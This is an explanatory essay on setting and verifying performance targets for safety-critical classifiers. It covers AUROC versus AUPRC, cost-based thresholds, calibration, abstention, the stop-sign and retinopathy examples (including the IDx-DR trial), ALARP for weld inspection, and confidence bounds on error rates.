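Bloomfield and colleagues argue that claims in a safety case concern a specific classifier with a particular threshold, so its precision and recall at that threshold are more relevant than its average precision over the whole curve. The detector in a deployed car runs at one threshold, so its performance at other thresholds contributes to the area under the curve but doesn't affect anyone on the road. The same argument applies to the AUROC.

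They also describe a possible requirement that instead sets minimum values for recall and precision. These values mark out a tolerable region in one corner of the precision-recall plot, and the chosen operating point must lie inside it. They advise against writing the threshold itself into the requirement, at least when confidence scores do not reliably match real probabilities. Retraining a model can shift its scores, so developers must then find the threshold again and show that the new operating point still meets the requirement.

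The usual reply is that developers have to choose among designs before anyone knows the threshold. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, recommend the AUROC for such comparisons because, without known costs, there is no reason to prefer correcting one ranking mistake over another. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that a single number makes comparison easier. If one classifier's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, the choice is simple, and *Resolving power* (2023) reports that the AUROC and AUPRC then rank the two classifiers the same way. The two metrics can disagree when the ROC curves cross, as those of A and B do.

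Areas such as the AUROC are therefore useful for narrowing down a list of designs, but they are weak evidence in the finished safety case. Van Calster and colleagues consider the AUROC essential to report, but they say that no value of it is high enough to label a model "useful". *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains that, for a calibrated model, the AUROC amounts to an average cost over many thresholds, with the model's own scores determining how much each threshold counts. Two models' AUROCs can therefore reflect different relative costs for misses and false alarms, even though the harm from a missed tumour does not depend on which model missed it.

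### The dispute over rare positives

Many developers believe that AUPRC is a better metric than the area under the ROC curve when positives are rare. Richardson and colleagues trace this belief to a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, which remarked that ROC curves can give "an overly optimistic view" when one class is much larger. Textbooks and the documentation of scikit-learn, a popular Python library, later cited the paper. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still makes this argument, on the ground that a classifier with a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) also says the ROC curve can be misleading when classes are imbalanced.

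Richardson and colleagues reply that the ROC curve hides no information. They simulated three classifiers on 10,000 cases with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each classifier's typical AUROC stayed the same across these ratios, while its AUPRC changed greatly. In one example, the same point on the ROC curve gave a precision of 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. Anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate either precision from the ROC curve.

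McDermott and colleagues show exactly where the two areas differ. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen positive, FPR(t) the false positive rate with the threshold at t, and A(t) the share of all cases that would then set off an alarm. Averaging over the positives,

AUROC = 1 − mean of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × mean of [FPR(t) / A(t)]

Dividing by A(t) gives more weight to false alarms at high thresholds, where alarms are few. Among the ten scans, swapping the healthy scan at 0.80 with the tumour at 0.70 raises the AUROC by 0.04 and average precision by 0.05. Swapping the healthy scan at 0.40 with the tumour at 0.30 also raises the AUROC by 0.04, but it raises average precision by only 0.02.

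"A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance" concludes that the choice between the two metrics should depend on the harm each kind of error does rather than on the class sizes. When misses are more serious, as in early cancer screening, the threshold will be low and mistakes among low-scoring cases matter most, so the paper recommends AUROC. It recommends AUPRC when false alarms are more serious, for example when a laboratory can test only the most promising drug molecules. Its search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it.

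This rule is right in principle, but choosing a threshold is often harder than it suggests. In the screening programme, missing a tumour is a serious error, yet the radiologists' workload forces the threshold up. Average precision correctly ranks classifier A higher there, while AUROC doesn't separate the two classifiers. Workload often constrains the threshold when positives are rare, because even a small false positive rate produces more alarms than people can check. This probably explains some of AUPRC's popularity.

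AUPRC has other drawbacks. *Resolving power* warns that estimates of the precision-recall curve are imprecise in small or very imbalanced samples. AUPRC can also favour groups in which positives are more common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%, and repeatedly adjusted the scores to raise the overall AUPRC. This mostly improved results for the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the experiment the AUROC of the 1% group fell. Adjusting the scores to raise AUROC instead improved results for both groups. The evidence from four real datasets was weaker, with mixed results where the groups had similar prevalences.

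*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both area-under-the-curve metrics for applications that must limit the proportion of false alarms among all alarms. It instead maximizes recall while keeping this proportion under a cap. When a system has a known limit on false alarms, this approach or recall at a fixed false positive rate is more informative than either area.

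### Setting the threshold from costs

If people can agree on the costs of the two errors, they can calculate the threshold. Suppose the classifier gives a scan a probability p of containing a tumour, and this probability is correct. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, each measured against the correct decision for the same patient. An alarm is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule of choosing the class with the lowest expected cost. Here that means raising an alarm when

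(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. About 99 out of 100 borderline alarms will then be false, which is correct given how much worse a miss is. *Mathematics of Data Science* notes that the common default of 0.5 is rarely optimal in practice.

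The formula does not include prevalence because a correct probability already accounts for it. Prevalence does affect the threshold when a developer picks the one that maximises Youden's index (recall + specificity − 1). Van Calster and colleagues object that this implicitly sets the threshold at the prevalence, so how much a missed case counts depends on how rare the disease is, regardless of how much harm it does.

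People often disagree about how bad each kind of error is. In prostate cancer screening, as Flores and colleagues point out, a missed cancer can lead to death, a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction, and patients weigh these outcomes differently. Van Calster and colleagues report that in discussions about ADNEX with doctors from different countries, reasonable thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. A doctor who chooses 5% accepts 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer treated correctly, while one who chooses 40% accepts 1.5.

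A dispute like this does not always affect whether to use the classifier. Developers can plot its net benefit at every threshold in the disputed range, a method called decision curve analysis. ADNEX had a higher net benefit at every threshold from 5% to 40% than giving all the women advanced surgery or giving it to none of them. All of these doctors therefore had reason to use the model, even though they would have disagreed about whether a woman with a 20% risk should have advanced surgery. If one classifier has the higher net benefit in part of the range and another has it elsewhere in the range, people have to settle the dispute before they can say which is better.

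### When the probabilities are wrong

The cost rule works only if the stated probabilities are correct. Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the event occurs, so about 10% of the scans that receive a probability of 10% should contain a tumour. In the study by Van Calster and colleagues, ADNEX gave probabilities that were too low. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the formula gives a threshold of 10%, but a threshold of 6% minimised the cost in their data.

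Larger errors can come from the training data. A model might give correct probabilities on a balanced set, with as many tumours as healthy scans, and then be used in a clinic where 1% of patients have a tumour. If the scans in each class look the same in both settings, the true odds are the stated odds divided by 99, so a stated probability of 50% corresponds to a true probability of 1%. A hospital that sets the threshold at a stated 1% would flag scans with a true risk as low as about one in 10,000, and its radiologists would have to review a very large number of false alarms.

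Some confidence scores are not probabilities of the event, so the cost rule does not directly apply to them. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of YOLO, an object detector whose confidence combines the chance that an object exists with how well the drawn box fits it. A confidence of 50% could mean that there is an even chance of an object and the box fits perfectly, or that an object certainly exists but the box fits poorly.

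To check calibration, developers usually group cases by stated probability and compare each group's average with the share of positives in it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute difference, weighted by group size. For 1,000 invented cases:

| Average stated probability | Cases | Positives | Observed share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 8 | 1% | 1 point |
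| 20% | 150 | 45 | 30% | 10 points |
| 70% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.8 percentage points, or 0.028. That is nearly three times the decision threshold for a system in which a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The ECE also depends on how the developer groups the predictions. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a calibration plot, which shows which predicted risks are too high and which are too low.

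A well-calibrated classifier is not necessarily useful. A model that gives every patient the same 1% probability has an ECE of zero if 1% of them have a tumour, but it cannot distinguish between patients. A classifier can also rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91, but no woman would reach the threshold for advanced surgery.

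The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative:

Brier score = mean of (y − p)²

A lower Brier score is better. A predicted probability of 90% contributes 0.01 if the case is positive and 0.81 if it is negative. A model that always predicts the prevalence π scores π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at a prevalence of 50% but only 0.0099 at 1%, so a low Brier score for a rare event may be only weak evidence that a model predicts well. Developers can correct for this with the scaled Brier score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to that of the constant model.

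Flores and colleagues explain that the Brier score is proportional to the average loss from using the model when every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Thresholds below 1% therefore get only a hundredth of the weight, although they are the ones that matter when a miss is at least a hundred times worse than a false alarm. They propose a bounded version that averages only over the range of thresholds that people consider plausible. In a language model's review of 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, fewer than 15% used even the ordinary Brier score to evaluate classifiers, while more than half of the papers at two of the conferences used accuracy.

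Developers can often reduce miscalibration fairly easily by fitting a simple function that converts the model's scores into better probabilities, using labelled cases from the place where they will use the model. This does not change the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays the same. They can also skip the probabilities and use the labelled cases to find the threshold with the lowest total cost, as in the 6% result for ADNEX. Either way, the test that supports the safety claim needs fresh cases.

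### Passing a case to a person

A classifier can also abstain and hand a case to a person. This adds a second threshold. Let C_R be the cost of a review, and suppose for simplicity that the reviewer is always right. Abstaining is then the cheapest choice when

C_R / C_FN < p < 1 − C_R / C_FP

If the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 100 for a miss and 0.2 for a review, the classifier should clear scans whose probability of being positive is below 0.2%, raise an alarm for those above 80%, and send the rest for review. These thresholds assume that the reviewer makes no mistakes. Mistakes increase the expected loss from a review, which narrows the range of probabilities for which review is the best choice.

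Abstentions can make a test result look much better than it is. Suppose the classifier abstains on 1,000 of 10,000 scans, and those 1,000 contain 40 of the 100 tumours. It catches 57 of the remaining 60. The developer could report a recall of 95% by leaving out the abstentions, but the classifier by itself has found only 57% of the tumours. If radiologists find 36 of the 40 tumours in the abstained scans, the hospital finds 93% overall. A safety case needs this last figure, which requires measuring how well the radiologists do on the hard cases they actually receive. It also needs the number of abstentions, since 1,000 extra scans may be more than the radiologists can read carefully.

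Bloomfield and colleagues describe two measures calculated over all inputs, including those on which the classifier abstains. The remaining error rate is the share of inputs that the classifier labels wrongly with confidence above a set threshold, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share that it labels correctly with confidence above that threshold. The classifier abstains on the rest. A classifier that always abstains has a remaining error rate of zero, so the two rates need to be reported together. In one experiment they report, some methods confidently and correctly labelled more than 80% of images of German traffic signs while confidently mislabelling fewer than 0.1%.

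The remaining error rate is a good measure of danger only if the system has a safe fallback. A hospital can leave an uncertain scan for a radiologist the next morning. A car has a few seconds and may have no human available to decide, so it might slow down or stop. Bloomfield and colleagues note that a car that slowed down or stopped at every uncertain image would be very safe but ineffective. But stopping on a motorway can cause a collision, so the developer also has to count some abstentions there as hazardous.

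## How is a safety target for a metric set?

The cost rule gives a decision threshold, but it doesn't determine whether the classifier is good enough to use at that threshold. A developer who writes "recall of at least 0.9" into a specification should be able to explain why 0.9 is enough. Pai observes that the link between a system's safety objective and the requirements on its machine-learned parts is often unclear. Engineers can derive the target from the safety objective, agree on it with a regulator before a trial, or set it at the point where further improvement would cost too much.

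### From a hazard to a metric

Deriving a safety target begins with identifying the hazard and the classifier error that can cause it. For example, if the hazard is a car driving through a junction without stopping, the error is a missed stop sign.

The engineer then has to convert units, because the objective is usually per hour or per flight, while the danger arises once per encounter with a sign. For misses, the conversion is

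hazardous events per hour = encounters per hour × P(miss in an encounter) × P(harm after a miss)

Suppose a car meets ten stop signs an hour, one missed sign in 50 leads to a collision, and the objective is at most one such collision in 10 million hours. The car may then miss at most one sign in 2 million. The recall this requires per image depends on how many images the car takes of each sign and how its software combines them.

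*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for requirements on a machine-learned component. A requirement such as "recall of at least 0.9" gives only a metric and its limit. In the template, the engineer also states the operating context, any further condition, the number of inputs over which the limit applies, the tolerable probability of failure, and the confidence in the requirement.

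### Twelve images of one sign

Pai derives a target for the aircraft system that warns a taxiing crew about No Entry signs. The safety assessment classifies a malfunction of the warning as minor, which allows one malfunction per 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree allocates 4 in 10,000 per flight to missed signs, and the assessment halves this by assuming that an average flight lasts four hours and includes two signs. The target for the detector is therefore a missed-sign rate of at most 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

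The limit's unit is slightly imprecise. Dividing by two signs gives a limit per sign, but Pai applies that limit to a whole taxi operation. If a taxi operation includes two signs, the limit per sign should be 1 in 10,000. The final requirement satisfies either reading.

The number of images used for each decision depends on the aircraft's speed and braking, the pilot's reaction time and the detection range. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (about 15 metres a second) and brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared. The pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the system must detect signs up to 85 metres away. Reacting and braking take about 66 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The system bases its decision on 12 images.

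The software confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order, so the system fails if the detector misses it in 7 or more. Let p be the probability that the detector misses the sign in one image, and assume for now that each image is an independent trial. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

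Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are the misses. With p = 0.1, the terms are:

| Misses in 12 images | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ | 0.0000468 |
| 8 | 495 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁴ | 0.0000032 |
| 9 | 220 × 0.1⁹ × 0.9³ | 0.0000002 |
| 10 to 12 | | below 0.00000001 |
| Total | | 0.0000502 |

The system misses about 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of what the objective allows. Its miss rate would reach the allowed 2 in 10,000 if the per-image miss rate were about 0.124. Pai therefore limits the detector's true miss rate to 0.124 and its miss rate in testing to 0.1, so its recall in testing must be at least 0.9. The gap between the two limits allows for the error in a finite test, and Pai also uses it to calculate how much test data the developer needs.

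Halving the per-image miss rate p from 0.1 to 0.05 makes a missed sign about 100 times rarer, while doubling it to 0.2 makes a missed sign nearly 80 times more common.

The tolerable per-image miss rate also depends on how many detections the software needs to confirm a sign. It would rise to about 0.17 if the software needed only 5 detections and fall to about 0.08 if it needed 7. In an earlier assessment of the same system, Dmitriev and colleagues (2024) required 5 detections and tolerated a per-image miss rate of 0.19. They used the Poisson distribution instead of the binomial, a choice Pai criticises as poorly justified. For their settings, the binomial sum gives about 4 missed signs in 10,000, twice the objective.

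One of Pai's ten requirements fits the objective less well. It limits the share of missed images in a sequence to 0.187, which is the average share plus one standard deviation when p is 0.1. Three misses in 12 images exceed that limit. A detector with p = 0.1 makes three or more misses in about 11% of sequences, and the software would still confirm the sign in nearly all of them. An engineer who applied this limit to every sequence would reject a detector that meets the objective.

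### When the misses come together

The figure of 5 in 100,000 depends on the images being independent. But they show the same sign through the same camera, about a tenth of a second apart, so if glare or faded paint hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, the detector misses a sign either in all 12 images or in none. With a per-image miss rate of 0.1, the system then fails for one sign in 10, which is 500 times the objective.

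The table compares some invented detectors. All but the last have a recall of exactly 0.9 per image.

| How the misses fall | Per-image miss rate | Signs missed | Relative to the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently in each image | 10% | 0.005% | a quarter |
| 1% of signs in every image, the others at random | 10% | 1.0% | 50 times |
| In three independent blocks of four images, each all hits or all misses | 10% | 2.8% | 140 times |
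| In all 12 images or in none | 10% | 10% | 500 times |
| In exactly 7 images for some signs, in none for the others | 10% | 17% | about 860 times |
| In every third image, for every sign | 33% | 0% | met |

Seven misses are enough to lose a sign, so the worst case, worse even than complete correlation, is for exactly seven misses to fall on each lost sign. An engineer who knew nothing about how the misses cluster would have to limit the per-image miss rate to about 1 in 8,600 to guarantee the objective. The per-image requirement can also be too strict. The detector in the last row fails it, with a recall of only 67%, but the system never misses a sign.

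Pai accepts that the images are correlated and that this violates the binomial model's assumptions, but replies that independence is assumed only to specify the requirements. To verify the system, the developer has to use realistic, correlated data and check it against all ten requirements, including the original limit of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. Pai also argues that the requirements meet the objective "by construction", and that random misses lie between the best case, a detector that is always right, and the worst, one that is consistently wrong.

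The point about verification is sound, and it makes the method usable. The argument from construction is much weaker because it holds only under the binomial model. A detector with a recall of 0.9 can lose anything from no signs to about one in six, so meeting the per-image figure is not enough to meet the objective. The safety claim has to rest on the per-taxi requirement, and supporting that requirement takes tests on whole approaches to signs, not just a recall of 0.9 and the binomial sum. The per-image figure is still a reasonable target during development, when a team wants to reject poor detectors quickly.

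Pai's figures are also cautious because the system relies on a single chain of camera, detector and software, and if any one of them fails, so does the warning. If a second, different detector were added, each detector could have a looser target, but engineers would have to check whether the two miss the same signs. Pai also suggests that the limit of 0.124 should eventually cover abnormal images, such as distorted ones, as well as ordinary unseen ones. The developer would then have to divide that limit between the two kinds of image.

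### False alarms and lane markings

Pai's requirements leave out false alarms. The analysis covers only scenes that contain a real No Entry sign and assumes that nothing else in view could pass for one. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic, and proposes a model with more than two outcomes as a next step.

Counting only missed signs affects the design of the system as well as the completeness of the safety argument. An engineer who does this would confirm a sign after a single detection, since that makes misses as rare as possible. In the fault tree, a false confirmation is also a malfunction of the detector, so one allowance would have to cover both errors.

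False alarms need a different unit of exposure too, because the detector can falsely confirm a sign at any time during taxiing but can miss one only where a sign exists. Suppose it wrongly reports a sign in 1% of images, independently. The chance of six or more false reports in a given 12 images is about one in a billion, and the total chance over 10 minutes at ten images a second is at most about 5 in a million. But a road sign beyond the airport fence that looks like a No Entry sign could appear in all 12 images, so a figure that assumes independent errors is useless.

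Shahbeigi and colleagues include both errors in their study of a car that keeps itself centred in a highway lane. A camera detects the lane markings, and a tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the centre. The safety target is that the car leaves the safe part of the road less than once in 100 million hours. From this they derive a requirement that the probability of the estimated position being wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames is at most 4.7 in a billion per hour. Their other limits imply a rate of 100 frames a second, so 143 frames take 1.4 seconds, in which the car travels about 44 metres.

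A single bad frame does little harm here, so the requirement concerns runs of bad frames. The model allows for persistent errors by having the failure probability grow exponentially over the 143 frames. It gives a maximum error rate of 0.027 per frame, or an accuracy of at least 0.973. Combining this with a limit on frames in which the detector reports no marking gives targets of recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995.

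The accuracy requirement is the weak point. Shahbeigi and colleagues lower it from the model's figure of 0.973 to 0.889, citing validation results and other safeguards in the car. The lower figure allows 111 errors in 1,000 frames, about four times the 27 allowed by the original. They leave the full derivations to later work, so a reviewer cannot check whether the other safeguards justify the difference, which limits the value of tracing the requirement back to a hazard.

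They are stricter than Pai about errors that recur. If the detector always fails on a particular input, the probability of failure is 1 whenever that input appears, and no average failure rate makes this acceptable. The developer must remove the cause, and must repeat the safety process after any reproducible failure in validation.

### Thresholds fixed before a clinical trial

Medical developers can agree on minimum values with a regulator before a trial begins. One example is IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In 2018 it became the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to diagnose without a clinician also interpreting the image.

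*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed eyes took the images after four hours of training. A specialist reading centre graded separate, more detailed images of the same eyes without seeing the system's answers. The positive class was "more than mild" retinopathy, including swelling at the centre of the retina.

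Both the system and the reading centre gave a result for 819 people. The system caught 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. A statistical model then adjusted the resulting rates slightly, mainly to correct specificity because the trial had deliberately recruited higher-risk patients partway through.

| | Stated threshold | Value the test had to rule out | Result | 95% confidence interval |
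|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 85% | below 75% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | below 77.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The second and third columns are easy to confuse. *IDx-DR*, the software firm Innolitics' copy of FDA's decision summary, gives 85% and 82.5% as the performance thresholds. But the trial counted as a success if it ruled out a recall below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The higher figures were the alternative hypotheses, which Abràmoff and colleagues chose to reflect expected enrolment and regulatory requirements. The trial established that the true specificity is above 82.5%, but not that the true recall is above 85%. The measured recall was above 85%, but its interval extends down to 81.8%.

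The result also depends on how developers count missing cases. The reading centre had no complete grading for 40 people. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the system had been wrong about all of them, recall would have been 80.7%, with an interval of 76.7% to 84.2%. The whole interval lies below 85%, but the system would still have passed the test against 75%.

Another 33 people got no answer from the system because their images were too poor, and 10 of them had the disease. Counting those 10 as misses would put recall at 83%. This would be harsh, because the FDA warns doctors to retest or refer any patient who gets no result, but the count still matters where doctors do not follow that advice. Studies can report results both ways, and *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* found lower recall and specificity after including patients without a usable image. A target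 should therefore state how to count these patients.

Fixing the terms in advance stops a developer from choosing the most flattering ones afterwards. The trial protocol, *A Multicenter Study to Evaluate Performance of an Automated Device*, names recall and specificity as the endpoints and refers to a separate plan for the analysis. An outside contractor locked the system, including its decision threshold, before the trial and kept the company from accessing it until the data were final, so nobody could change the threshold after seeing the errors.

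Committing to a target early makes the result more credible, but accepting that the system may miss up to 15% of patients with the disease still needs a justification. Abràmoff and colleagues compare the target with current care. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly caught an average of 33%, 34% and 73% of cases respectively, by the same standard. They also note that an eye specialist sees every patient the system flags, so a false alarm should not lead to unnecessary treatment. This helps to justify a lower threshold for specificity than for recall. The system also caught 37 of the 38 patients with vision-threatening disease, a higher proportion than for cases overall.

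A patient with a negative result is supposed to be tested again later, which may make a single miss less serious. If the errors in two tests were independent, the system would miss about 1.6% of patients with the disease both times. If the same feature of an eye caused a miss each time, the figure would stay near 13%. The 12 runway images raise the same correlation problem, but here the images are taken months or years apart.

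An almost identical system had reached a recall of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower figure in the trial partly to the novice photographers and a more demanding reference standard. A developer who based the target on the laboratory result would have set one that the system could not meet in a clinic.

### Current FDA practice

The FDA's decision on IDx-DR created a regulatory class for retinal diagnostic software. The class is still in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, and Innolitics reproduces its conditions. These require developers to evaluate recall, specificity, precision and negative predictive value under the expected conditions of use. Developers must also give a confidence interval for each metric and measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera. If they use several samples from one patient, they must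 adequately justify any assumption that the samples are independent.

The conditions set no minimum value for any metric, so targets can differ between devices for the same disease. In 2022, FDA cleared AEYE-DS, another system that screens for more than mild diabetic retinopathy. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists the device's goals as recall above 82% and specificity above 87%. The recall target was lower than IDx-DR's, and the specificity target was higher. With two images per eye, AEYE-DS achieved 93% recall and 91% specificity.

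Another summary of that clearance, by Innolitics, states that specificity with two images per eye fell slightly below its goal, and that the clearance document dismissed the shortfall because recall was high. This account does not match the listed figures, so it is weak evidence of how strictly FDA enforces such goals.

Later versions of a device can use an earlier version as the benchmark. Innolitics' summary of the clearance of IDx-DR 2.3 compares it with version 2.0 and gives no fixed minimum. Recall was 87.7% for version 2.3 and 87.4% for version 2.0, and specificity was 90.1% and 89.5%, respectively. Such a comparison guards against a decline in performance, but it also carries forward anything arbitrary in the original threshold.

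FDA's general guidance on AI devices is only partly complete. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what developers should submit, but it is still a draft that FDA marks "Not for implementation". FDA has put the final version on its B-list of planned guidance, which has lower priority than the A-list.

FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans that let a developer and FDA agree in advance on future changes to an AI device. Such plans matter for performance targets because retraining can move a classifier's operating point. The developer of IDx-DR already had to provide a protocol stating how large a change would require a new submission.

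### As low as reasonably practicable

A fixed threshold gives a developer no reason to improve a classifier that already meets it. The British principle of reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) provides one, because it requires the people responsible for a system to keep reducing risk until the effort of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit.

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, apply the principle to a classifier that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. An undetected defect can eventually cause a leak or a rupture. They define model risk as the expected cost of acting on a model's outputs. For a weld whose true condition is s,

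model risk(s) = Σ P(output | s) × cost(decision after that output, s)

where the sum covers all the outputs that the model could give. A model whose outputs nobody uses has no risk in this sense, however poor it is.

They tested the classifier on 246 images:

| True condition | Reported sound | Reported cracking | Reported porosity | Reported lack of penetration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 72 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
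| Cracking | 2 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Porosity (small cavities) | 7 | 0 | 37 | 1 |
| Lack of penetration (missing weld metal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The classifier's accuracy is 94%, but its dangerous errors are the 9 defective welds it reported as sound. Di Francesco and colleagues assign a cost to each outcome. A manual inspection costs £350 and a repair costs between £500 and £3,000. They assume that about three-quarters of failures are minor and cost around £50,000, and that the rest are major and cost £240,000 on average. The mean cost of an unrepaired lack of penetration is therefore about £97,500. An unrepaired crack costs half as much, and unrepaired porosity a tenth as much.

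They then compare three procedures. An inspector reads every image, or the classifier decides alone, or the classifier decides but passes a weld to the inspector when it reports cracking or lack of penetration. The expected costs per image, including repairs, are:

| True condition | Inspector | Classifier alone | Classifier with inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
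| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The inspector has the lowest cost for each of the three kinds of defect, and the combined procedure has the lowest cost for sound welds. If the defects are equally common, the combined procedure has the lowest total cost when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

The combined procedure catches no more defects than the classifier alone, because the inspector sees only welds that the classifier has already flagged. The inspector can remove false alarms but cannot find defects in welds that the classifier reported as sound. To reduce misses, the operator would have to send the inspector some of the welds that the classifier clears, for example those with scores near the threshold.

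The result for lack of penetration depends strongly on uncertainty about rare misses. The classifier caught all 60 of these defects, yet the calculation favours the inspector. Di Francesco and colleagues use a Bayesian estimate that starts with equal weight on every output, so it still gives a miss a probability of 1 in 64 after 60 correct answers. The possibility of a miss accounts for about £1,500 of the £4,502.

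The same costs imply a target for recall. If we ignore confusion between defect types, the classifier is cheaper than the inspector for this defect when it misses fewer than about 1 in 270 instances of it.

The cheapest procedure may not meet the ALARP test, which depends on whether the cost of reducing risk further would be disproportionate to the benefit. For 1,000 welds, of which 900 are sound and the rest are equally divided among the three defects, the combined procedure costs about £109,000 less in total than manual inspection but leaves about seven defective welds unrepaired. Manual inspection would avoid roughly £180,000 in failure costs but add roughly £290,000 in other costs, or about 1.6 times the benefit. Someone still has to decide whether that is disproportionate. If the operator weights failures at three times their financial cost, manual inspection is clearly preferable, and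 the tolerable miss rate for lack of penetration falls from 1 in 270 to about 1 in 830.

Di Francesco and colleagues also calculate how much further testing of the classifier would be worth. For 100 images showing lack of penetration, it would be worth at most £5,107, even if it removed all uncertainty about the classifier's error rates. They consider model risk ALARP once more verification would cost more than it is worth.

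In this example, however, the £5,107 reflects a saving on inspections. Before any further tests, the best choice for these welds is an inspector, who is assumed never to make a mistake. The tests could only show that the classifier is good enough to replace the inspector and save the £350 fee. For sound welds, further testing is worth nothing because no result is likely to change the best procedure.

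Di Francesco and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect inspector is unrealistic, and explain that they assumed one to set the hardest benchmark for the classifier. This assumption determines the outcome of some comparisons. If the inspector missed 2% of the welds with lack of penetration, manual inspection would cost about £5,200 for each such weld, more than the classifier alone. The figures for ophthalmologists in the IDx-DR paper suggest that human error rates can be far higher than 2%, so an operator needs to measure the inspectors' error rate as well as the classifier's.

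For a real application, they ask safety auditors to check which decisions depend on the model and whether the developer has estimated its performance and the uncertainty in that estimate. Auditors should also check that the amount of verification suits the consequences of failure, that named people are responsible for oversight, and that the operator has documented why the remaining risk is tolerable.

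The costs in the weld example are purely financial. If a ruptured vessel could kill someone, the operator would have to put a value on that harm or set a separate limit on the probability of a rupture. With a separate limit, the engineer would again have to work out how many missed defects it allows.

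## How much testing supports a claimed error rate?

The weld classifier caught all 60 of the lack-of-penetration defects in its test, so its measured miss rate was zero, but that is only an estimate of its true miss rate. A classifier that misses 2% of such defects has a 30% chance of catching 60 in a row, and one that misses 5% has about a 5% chance.

*Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* (Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues, 2013) treats testing as a measurement with random error. If a classifier errs with probability p on each of n independent cases, its measured error rate varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the stop-sign detector that missed 25 of 500 signs, this is about one percentage point, and halving the standard deviation would take 2,000 signs.

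Published results often leave this uncertainty out. In *Classifier uncertainty*, Tötsch and Hoffmann (2020) collected 24 classifiers from papers in chemistry, biology and medicine, all with test sets of fewer than 500 cases. Only one was published with confidence intervals. Another, which predicts whether a cocaine sample is of high purity, correctly classified all 26 high-purity samples in its test set and 6 of the 8 others. Tötsch and Hoffmann calculate that its recall could be from 89% to almost 100%, and its specificity from 43% to 95%. The specificity range would matter to a judge, because some prosecutors treat high purity as evidence of intent to traffic.

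### Exact bounds and zero-failure tests

A safety argument usually needs only an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose a test of n independent cases produces k errors. The exact 95% upper confidence bound is the rate p that solves

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to i = k

The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer. For 25 misses in 500 signs, the bound is 6.9%, so the developer can claim a recall of at least 93.1% with 95% confidence. The developer could claim a recall of at least 95% with the same confidence only if the detector had missed 16 signs or fewer.

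"95% confidence" describes the method, and means that a classifier whose true error rate equals the bound would do at least this well in only one test in 20. The probability that this particular classifier is good enough may not be 95%, because it also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

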